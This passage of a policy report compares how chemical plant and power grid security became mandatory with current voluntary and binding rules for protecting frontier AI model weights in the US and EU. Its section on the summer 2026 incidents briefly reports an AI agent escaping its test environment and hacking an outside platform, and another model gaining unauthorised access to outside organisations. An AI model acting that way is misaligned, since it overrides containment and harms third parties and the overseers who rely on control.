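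The refiners Slaughter represented did not ask for a chemical security law, though they said they would accept a reasonable one. He told senators that competitive concerns "run both ways", because owners with less capital might have to close sites for no good reason if every refinery had to match the security of the world's largest companies. Barmasse supported legislation but wanted small companies to get help complying, and he doubted that many small users of chemicals would be attractive targets for terrorists.

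Rand Paul revived the argument about small companies in 2023. Eric Byer, who heads the chemical distributors' association, replied that 98 per cent of his members were small businesses and that they wanted CFATS back, according to the trade news service 3E. He admitted that it was unusual for a business to say "we want to be regulated". His members had been subject to the programme for years, and his association already required them to pass security inspections. A small company outside any association might have answered differently.

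### Whether industry support meant capture

Economists call regulation "captured" when it serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. Industry support for a rule doesn't prove capture, because companies may also support a rule that protects everyone at a cost they can afford. The laws' requirements are better evidence of whether capture occurred.

| What the ACC wanted | What the chemical law did |
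|---|---|
| DHS as regulator, with power to enforce | Gave DHS this role, including power to close sites |
| Performance standards for risky sites | Required them |
| No orders to use safer chemicals | Barred DHS from insisting on any particular measure |
| Secrecy for security plans | Protected them |
| Credit for its own code | Let DHS accept private programmes but did not require it to |
| Preemption of state rules | Said nothing, and from 2007 allowed most stricter state rules |

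The ACC got most of what it asked for. The industry won on safer chemicals, the issue where ACC members' interests conflicted most clearly with those of people living near plants. But a law captured by the industry would probably have accepted the ACC's code automatically and blocked stricter state rules, and it would not have let federal inspectors decide whether a company's security was good enough. It might also have put heavy costs on smaller competitors. CFATS, however, placed no further duties on most of the sites that reported to DHS, and many of the sites it classed as high-risk belonged to large companies.

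Congress enacted NERC's text for the grid law almost word for word, which makes the law look even more like capture. But it exposed the companies that had lobbied for it to fines of up to $1 million a day and let FERC demand standards they had not proposed. Utilities had more influence afterwards, when they drafted and voted on the individual standards. FERC had to order changes to the "reasonable business judgment" wording in the early security rules and to the exemptions in the 2023 winter rules, both of which favoured utilities.

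## Frontier AI security in 2026: what is voluntary and what is binding

As of December 2026, no US federal law sets a security standard for the companies that build the most capable AI models. California requires the largest of these companies to publish a security plan and follow it, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The European Union requires adequate protection, and a company can fall short of that even if it keeps all its own commitments. Most of what developers do beyond these requirements is voluntary.

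### What companies have promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, told the White House they would invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased model weights, but they did not say which attackers the safeguards would stop. Their own policies are more specific. Google DeepMind's policy recommends security levels modelled on RAND's, and Anthropic's ties stronger security to more capable models.

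But a company can rewrite its own policy. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a planned security standard so that it no longer had to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. Later that month it brought in the standard, which was still stricter than the previous one, with Claude Opus 4. The change may have honestly reflected what Anthropic's defences could do, since such employees are hard to stop, but it also made the standard easier to meet just before it took effect. OpenAI's policy of April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

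Outside checks have mostly covered the models rather than the companies' defences. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* describes agreements under which a Commerce Department centre examines new models for risks such as cyberattack and misuse. These examinations can show how dangerous a stolen model would be, but they don't measure how easily it could be stolen. A House proposal would have GAO audit the protection of model weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

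### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The Center for American Progress traces the order to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with alarming cyber capabilities. Trump had been due to sign a broader version on 21 May. He put off signing, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump said he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*.

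The text, published in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gives developers three options:

- They can ask the government whether a model they are building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
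- They can work with the government to choose those partners, who use the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure.

The order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence or government clearance for new models.

This arrangement tests what a model could do to other people's computers, not how well the developer guards the model. The order mentions cybersecurity and insider risk only as conditions on the government's access, to protect the developer's model while officials have it.

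A presidential memorandum issued three days later addresses theft more directly. It instructs defence and intelligence officials to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI, for example by sharing information and giving technical support. The memorandum does not regulate developers, but it offers the kind of help RAND thought they would need against the most capable states.

A White House official said that officials had finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline (Axios, 2026, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). They don't plan to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies that attended a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the framework, but that the public does not know which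 models it covers or who the trusted partners are. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published test could help a developer stay just below the threshold, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a company is keeping to the agreement.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other weaknesses. A major developer could decline to take part, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. Federal systems that hold sensitive details about models could also attract attackers, much as CISA's store of chemical security plans did in 2024.

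The framework may be less voluntary than it looks, because a developer deciding whether to cooperate has to consider how the government might respond to a refusal. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

### A duty to publish a plan

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that includes their cybersecurity practices for preventing insiders or outsiders from modifying or transferring unreleased model weights without authorisation.

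SB 53 requires developers to follow their plans, which makes it more than a disclosure law, but each company still decides how much to promise. Suppose one developer promises to keep out state hackers and another promises only to require passwords and two-factor login. If the first skips some of its planned measures, it breaks the law even if its weights remain much safer than the second's, so a cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise less.

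New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 called for protections against unauthorised access "including by sophisticated actors" and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the act close to California's law and cut the maximum fines by 90%. Illinois has a related law, SB 315.

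| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security duty | Publish a plan and follow it | Much the same | Give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate protection |
| Who sets the level | The company | The company | The law, with details in a voluntary code |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
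| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum European fine would be €600 million. A California fine of $1 million would be less than 0.01% of its turnover.

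### A duty to meet a standard

The EU AI Act applies its security duty to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but the Act itself does not define "adequate".

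A code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives the phrase some content. A developer that signs the code has to name the attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. It then has to adopt measures that meet this goal:

- keep a register of every place where weights are stored, encrypt them and limit access
- check the backgrounds of people who can reach unreleased weights
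- run models inside isolated environments, so that they can't copy themselves out
- have outsiders review the company's security

A company may replace a measure listed in the code with another that achieves the same aim, so the code works as a performance standard. The attackers named in the code are roughly those that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. The code covers state hackers, the most dangerous thieves, only if the company counts them among the other attackers it should expect, so whether a company must defend against them is open to dispute.

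The Act requires adequate protection whether or not a company signs the voluntary code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused and has to show another way that its protection is adequate.

The rules also differ on what a company must report, for example when an intruder copies the weights of an unreleased model but nobody has yet been hurt.

- In California, the theft is not a reportable "critical safety incident" unless it results in death or bodily injury.
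- Under the European code, the developer has to report it within five days.
- Under the FRONTIER Act, the main bill before Congress, the developer would have 72 hours.

California's definition leaves out model thefts that have not yet led to an injury, which is when a warning would be most useful. By the time someone is injured, the thief may have had the model for months.

### The incidents of summer 2026

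In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology, but not its models. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had told its staff about the breach but not the public or the FBI. In the incidents that drew lawmakers' attention in 2026, the intruders were AI companies' own models.

That summer an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A recent Anthropic model gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. Both accounts come from a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Neither incident was a theft of model weights, but a test environment that fails to contain a model may also be vulnerable to theft.

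OpenAI called its incident "unprecedented". Within days, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had a bill ready, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The bill would let DHS order leading developers to slow or shut down models it considered too dangerous. Developers would have to report incidents and build the technical means to obey such an order. The timing suggests that the incident sped up the bill, although Lieu and Moran had probably started work on it earlier.

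No law has followed. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

European officials could act under existing law. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies by 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month.

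Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents at all, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. If that exemption covers a model that breaks out of a test, the only standard backed by large fines would not apply to containment before release, when developers know least about what a model will do. The Commission's best answer may be that the code covers security throughout a model's life, including before release. But the code is voluntary and can't extend the Act.

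### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. They had circulated a draft in June, so the bill did not originate with the OpenAI incident. LegiScan's latest record, *US HB9925* (2026), lists the bill as still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) increases a developer's duties with its size:

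- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report unauthorised access to its weights, or loss of control of the model, within 72 hours.
- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a plan that covers the security of its weights. An independent auditor would check every year whether it followed the plan.
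- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge at least every six months whether the plan and the company's safeguards were adequate.

The plans would have to meet minimum requirements set by a new under secretary of commerce. This would address the main weakness of SB 53, which lets a company comply by promising very little. The size of the improvement would depend on the under secretary, who could require defences against state hackers or only a longer description of existing defences.

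The verifiers' standard is also loose, because they would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, not whether the company could stop a particular kind of attacker. A verifier could approve weak security for a model that promised great medical advances, even though the same model would be worth more to a thief.

Fines would run up to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million. Both the US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend it for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a full one. Violating such an order could cost $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

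The under secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law would not cover some of those models, and only Congress could extend it to them.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and its summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, its own minimum requirements would not be due until the end of June, and companies' plans not until January 2028. The advocacy group ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) gives the bill a mixed review.

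### Anthropic's draft and its critics

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The company said the bill reflected proposals it had been making since June. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that developers should protect their whole development environment, not just the model weights, against insiders and outsiders. It also argues that they should test their defences regularly, publish an outline of them and give a government agency the details on request.

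Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticized the draft but thought its provisions on company security and containment failures improved on the FRONTIER Act. The criticism was mainly about who would check the companies and who could stop them.

Under the draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Evaluators would not need a licence, and the department could never set standards for their work. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

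His worry applies especially to security, because a customer can't easily tell a thorough security audit from a superficial one. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would still hire their own verifiers, so the problem would remain, but a verifier that approved bad plans could lose its licence.

Under the draft, the government would have to persuade a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, before it could block the model. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. He also thought the draft could make it harder to stop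 a model than under existing law, because the draft would restrict state legislatures and courts as well.

Anthropic had a reason to want government orders to go through a court. The administration had already made it suspend one model, and a judge would give it some protection from an arbitrary order. But a stolen or escaped model can spread much faster than a court can hear evidence. After the criticism, Anthropic said its wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

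Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). His plan includes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. It also includes a speed limit on using AI to build stronger AI, and evaluators who work inside the companies with employee-like access. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the plan's five principles in turn. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay was voluntary, so the company could end it.

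Evaluators inside the company could see what a published plan leaves out, such as an engineer sharing a password or an alarm that nobody answers. But they would also be insiders whom a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit, so the companies would have to vet them as carefully as their own staff.

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. Anthropic could afford the evaluators more easily than a small rival, and its October draft shows that it wanted rules it could accept. But a government with the power to block risky training could also block Anthropic's, and safety advocates complained in October that the company had proposed giving the government too little of that power.

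## What the two shifts had in common and how far they carry over to frontier AI

Chemical plants and the power grid both came under enforceable federal rules in June 2007, but by different routes.

| | Chemical plants | Power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Blackout of 14 August 2003 |
| Did the sector itself fail? | No | Yes |
| Earlier voluntary rules | Safety code from 1989, security code only from 2002 | Reliability rules from 1968, cyber rules from August 2003 |
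| Draft law ready before the event? | No | Yes, from 1999 |
| Industry support | Main association from late 2002, on its own terms; some other groups opposed | Broad, from 1999 |
| Legislative vehicle | Annual act funding DHS, 2006 | General energy act, 2005 |
| From event to enforceable rule | 5 years 9 months | 3 years 10 months |

The last row flatters the grid. Counting from the 1965 blackout, the wait was more than 41 years.

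In both industries, a trade body ran voluntary rules, said that these could not bind everyone and asked Congress for a law. A frightening event had also caught the public's attention in each case. But each law passed only as part of a larger bill that Congress wanted for other reasons, after separate bills had failed.

The grid had a draft law waiting and an official investigation that traced the blackout to broken and missing rules. The chemical industry had neither, and it also faced disputes that the grid did not, over who would regulate it and whether the government could make plants switch to safer chemicals. These differences may explain why the chemical rules took two years longer. Even with the draft, which had been before Congress for four years when the blackout came, the grid's law took two more years because of disputes over the rest of the energy bill.

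Two cases can't prove that any of these factors causes a mandate. This report includes both because they ended in a law, so they don't show how often the same factors fail to produce one. Between 1999 and 2003, for example, the grid had voluntary rules, a draft law, broad industry support and recent blackouts, but Congress didn't pass the law. The two cases also aren't independent, because the same Congress passed both laws and the same president signed them.

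### Pipelines, water and telephone networks

Other industries offer a rough check. In May 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks up a company's data until it pays, and the company shut down a major East Coast fuel pipeline. The Transportation Security Administration, which had relied on voluntary guidelines for pipelines, issued a binding order that month and a stricter one in July. It could act so quickly because it already had the legal power.

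The attack also helped bring about a 2022 law that will make operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA missed its legal deadline for writing the detailed rule. The rule was still pending on 28 September 2026, Poireault (2026) reported in *US*. It covers far more companies than the pipeline orders did, so some of the delay is understandable.

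The EPA's cybersecurity policy for water systems, by contrast, did not last. In March 2023 the agency told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Opponents sued, arguing that it had skipped the required procedure and exceeded its powers, and it withdrew the policy in October, according to the Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026). In a statement carried by Water Online (2026), the senators behind a later bill attributed the withdrawal to state lawsuits over the EPA's lack of explicit authority. The EPA had feared a similar outcome in 2002, when it dropped its plan to regulate chemical plant security under an existing law.

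Cyberattacks then hit water systems in at least seven states in July 2026. By then the water sector had most of what the grid had in 2003, including a draft law and support from trade associations. One of them, AWWA, has asked Congress to consider H.R. 2594, which would create an independent body to write cybersecurity requirements under the EPA's supervision, much as NERC does for the grid under FERC. But Ampyx Cyber's *Water Cybersecurity Regulation* noted in late August that the bill had sat in committee without a hearing since April 2025. A rival bill, the *Water Cyber Shield Act of 2026*, was introduced on 7 August and would give the regulatory powers to the EPA itself.

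It is too early to call this a failure, since the grid law came two years after the blackout. Congress may also feel less urgency about water. The Congressional Research Service notes that water systems generally don't connect to each other, so an attack on one doesn't spread to the next state.

The telephone network gives the most reason to doubt that a theft of model weights would bring mandatory security rules. Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, broke into American telecoms companies. Nearly two years later, two leading senators introduced a bill to create voluntary standards (Starks 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). The telecoms regulator had meanwhile rolled back binding standards, according to *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS.

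These cases suggest that existing legal authority matters more than the chemical and grid histories show, because both of those industries needed Congress to authorize mandatory rules. No federal agency has clear authority to set security rules for AI developers, so in this respect AI looks more like the water sector than the pipeline sector.

### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues studied a wider set of precedents for RAND in 2025. They count seven sets of rules but list eight: those for chemicals, the grid, nuclear plants, contractors that hold classified information, defence contractors' computers, cloud services for federal agencies, health records and payment cards. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. Few of them worked for AI companies at the time, and some federal officials were reluctant to talk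 during the change of administration.

The study sets out four ways to improve security at AI developers:

- **Government-enforced standards.** Congress would give an agency power to inspect developers, fine them and halt training. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to defend against state attackers and let government teams test whether they could.
- **Authorisation for federal use.** A developer would need an outside security assessment before federal agencies could use its models. It could avoid the requirements by not selling to the government.
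- **Industry certification.** A consortium would write standards, accredit auditors and publish the results. Companies could choose whether to join, but members would have to comply.
- **Voluntary collaboration.** Companies would choose their own security measures, and the government would help with technical standards, intelligence, test attacks and staff vetting.

Mitch and colleagues rate the options as follows.

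| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Voluntary collaboration | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are predictions. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that there was too little public data on companies' security to draw firm conclusions about which approach works best. "High" in the first row therefore means only that a mandate could demand the most. Their cases show how a mandate can fall short in practice. The health regulator's investigative staff shrank by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, while breaches and complaints rose sharply.

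They don't recommend the same option to every policymaker. They think a policymaker who believes frontier AI could cause a catastrophe has reason to choose the first, while someone who sees more moderate risks could settle for a lighter option.

### Where the comparison holds

**Harm to outsiders.** Chemical plants are a closer precedent than the power grid, because a stolen model, like stolen chlorine, can hurt people who have no dealings with the company that lost it. AI developers have a stronger commercial reason than chemical companies to prevent theft, since a rival could profit from stolen weights. But a model's commercial value may not match the damage it could do, so a rule should start from the possible harm, as CFATS did when it sorted sites into tiers.

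Setting security tiers by danger will be harder for AI than for chemical plants. DHS could model how far a chlorine cloud would drift, whereas RAND's example tiers for AI use the amount of computing in training as a stand-in for danger. Mitch and colleagues also concede that there is little precedent for a developer's security lapse causing serious harm to society.

**Uneven practice.** Leading AI developers follow different security standards and tighten their defences at different thresholds. The power grid is the more useful warning because utilities once decided for themselves which of their assets were critical, and many listed none. AI developers likewise decide which of their models need the strongest protection.

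In other industries where companies also vouched for their own security, auditors later found gaps. The Defense Department let contractors do this until audits in 2019 found that basics such as multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) were missing. The health regulator found widespread failings when it began to audit organisations that had mostly assessed themselves. Many of these organisations were smaller and less technically skilled than AI developers, so AI companies may have smaller gaps. A rule for AI should still define which models it covers and have outsiders check the defences.

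**Competitive pressure.** The grid is again the closer match to frontier AI. Security cost chemical makers a tiny share of their sales, but a utility that ignored a safety limit could sell more power within the hour. Security takes AI developers time as well as money. If researchers need approval each time they work with the weights, their next model may come out after a rival's.

Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and each has a 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen each year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 27 per cent. If two of the developers cut their risk to 1 per cent and the third does nothing, the chance is still about 12 per cent, and it could be higher because thieves who fail at the first two may turn to the third. A rule therefore has to cover every developer with a comparable model. AI developers may not police themselves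 as utilities tried to, because a theft from a competitor may do them little harm, whereas one utility's failure can cut power to its neighbours.

Both industries need help that only government can give. Chemical companies needed the terrorist watchlist, and AI developers need to know whether a job applicant has ties to a foreign intelligence service. Full security clearances would exclude the many AI researchers who aren't US citizens. More limited checks could include them, but Mitch and colleagues say these would need new legal authority.

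Government teams can also test a company's defences using classified knowledge of how foreign states attack. CISA once spent eight months on such a test of a federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three months.

None of this help requires a mandate, so it supports the case for voluntary cooperation at least as much as the case for regulation. But the help depends on budgets, and DHS's fiscal year 2027 request for CISA's work with infrastructure owners and other agencies is about 65 per cent below the 2026 level, according to GAO. A law could guarantee vetting and testing to developers that meet its standards, which would also give developers a reason to accept the law.

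### Where the comparison breaks down

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, whereas CFATS covered thousands of sites and NERC's rules apply to more than a thousand companies, so neither precedent fits well. Nuclear power may be a closer one, because it has few operators and an industry body that has reported poorly performing plants to the federal regulator.

With so few companies, inspectors could get to know each one and judge its security plan, which makes performance standards more practical. The regulator also wouldn't have to rely on companies to identify themselves, as DHS did before the explosion at West, Texas. On the other hand, a few companies can more easily reach a voluntary agreement and watch each other. They could also gain a lot of influence over a regulator that hires its experts from them.

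The grid's security rules take effect too slowly to be a good model for frontier AI. FERC approved a new version of its substation security standard on 10 September 2026, with a deadline of 1 October 2028, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIP-014-4 Approved*. A developer that released a new model every six months would release four in that time.

The chemical programme's performance standards held up better over time, but the guidance explaining them did not. For AI, the law could set goals and require the regulator to revise the technical details on a fixed schedule. Congress put an expiry date on the regulator's authority under CFATS, but expiry dates would be more useful on the technical details. The regulator would also need the power to lower the computing threshold for coverage, a power the FRONTIER Act would not give it.

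The grid's cyber standards are a better precedent than the chemical rules for protecting frontier AI from theft by states, because they have to deal with state hackers. CFATS was aimed at terrorists, and the grid's reliability rules mostly at accidents and carelessness. The closest precedent in RAND's set is the programme for contractors that hold classified information, which prescribes detailed procedures and can end a company's access to classified work.

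A rule for AI should specify which attackers a company must be able to stop. It should also judge the company by its defences rather than by whether it was breached, since a foreign intelligence service may get past good defences. CSIS argues that even strong mandates can't deter foreign states on their own, and that governments also need tools such as sanctions and indictments.

Inspectors might do better to read security plans at the company and leave them there. A central store of these plans would attract the same thieves, a risk the Congressional Research Service also raises for water systems.

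**Theft of model weights can go unnoticed.** A thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place, so the company may never find out. The 2003 blackout, by contrast, was obvious to everyone in New York. Still, some intrusions into the grid have also been hard to notice. According to CSIS, hackers linked to China spent nearly a year inside the network of a small Massachusetts utility, collecting information about its operations and the layout of the grid.

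The most important difference may be that the theft of a model might not create a public event at all, whereas public disasters helped to produce both earlier laws. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a company is secure. The chemical rules are a somewhat closer precedent than the grid's reliability rules because they covered theft as well as explosions and leaks. A rule for AI would need to require monitoring, prompt reports of suspected intrusions and regular tests in which outsiders try to steal the weights.

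AI security standards are immature. NERC had nearly four decades of operating rules to draw on when its standards became binding, much more than AI security has. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's Security Levels 2 to 4 with five existing sets of standards and guidance. Several of the measures, including staged attempts to steal a company's own weights, had no detailed standard. Some promising hardware protections were also untested at the scale of the largest data centres.

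FERC made NERC's first reliability standards binding even though many still needed work. An AI regulator could similarly make familiar controls compulsory now and set goals for protections that engineers are still developing. The danger is that the modest first rules last, as they did for the grid's low-impact systems.

**Foreign rivals.** American utilities don't compete with foreign grids the way AI developers compete with Chinese companies. Chemical makers are the better precedent because they face imports, and the American Chemistry Council still asked for binding rules. But AI developers may have more to lose from delay, and Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could help competitors in China.

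Security rules can delay a developer, but unlike most regulation, they can also prevent a theft that would give a competitor the model itself. Suppose new measures would delay an American developer by two months and prevent a theft that would save a foreign rival a year. The measures are worth the delay if the theft would otherwise have more than a one-in-six chance of happening. They are worth less if the rival already has an equally good model or can download one. A regulator should therefore favour measures that protect the most for each week of delay, and relax them when a model is no longer worth stealing.

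### The case for staying voluntary

Nobody yet knows how to keep the most capable states out of an AI company, which is a good reason to be careful about writing rules for this. Officials would probably require the measures they already understand, and companies would have to document them. The paperwork would take time from people who might otherwise invent better defences, as it has at some utilities.

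Voluntary help could also start sooner, because the government could share intelligence and test companies' defences without waiting for Congress. Developers have plenty of money and their own reasons to protect their most valuable asset. On this argument, if RAND could not tell which kind of regime produces the best security, Congress should hesitate before imposing the most expensive kind.

Supporters of a mandate can reply that much of the work is well understood. Limiting access to model weights and requiring multifactor authentication are routine, and defence contractors who vouched for their own security still neglected ordinary precautions. A performance standard would leave companies free to develop better measures. Voluntary help can also disappear, as much of CISA's help for chemical plants did.

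The reply is convincing for basic security measures but weaker for defences against the most capable states, where a regulator could demand a result that no company knows how to achieve.

### The case for a mandate now

In both earlier industries, enforceable rules came roughly four to six years after the triggering event. On that timetable, a major theft of model weights in early 2027 would lead to binding rules between late 2030 and late 2032. A developer can't take back copied weights the way a chemical plant can replace a broken fence or a utility can restore power. If the theft stayed secret, rulemaking might never begin.

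A law passed before a disaster could start with familiar controls, incident reports and outside tests. The regulator would then have time to hire inspectors and learn how the companies work. Congress already has the FRONTIER Act to debate, much as it had NERC's draft before 2003.

People who prefer to wait can answer that a new law would bring its own delays, as the chemical security law did. They can also say that a weak federal standard might be worse than none if it overrode stricter state laws or led companies to treat passing an audit as proof that they could stop a foreign intelligence service. The scale of the danger also remains uncertain.

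The objection about delay is weaker for AI, because DHS had to sort through tens of thousands of sites, while an AI regulator would start with a handful of companies. A weak standard is a more serious concern, because Congress would probably begin with something the industry could accept, as it did for chemicals and the grid. Congress could limit the damage by letting the regulator raise the standard without a new law and by leaving states free to require more.
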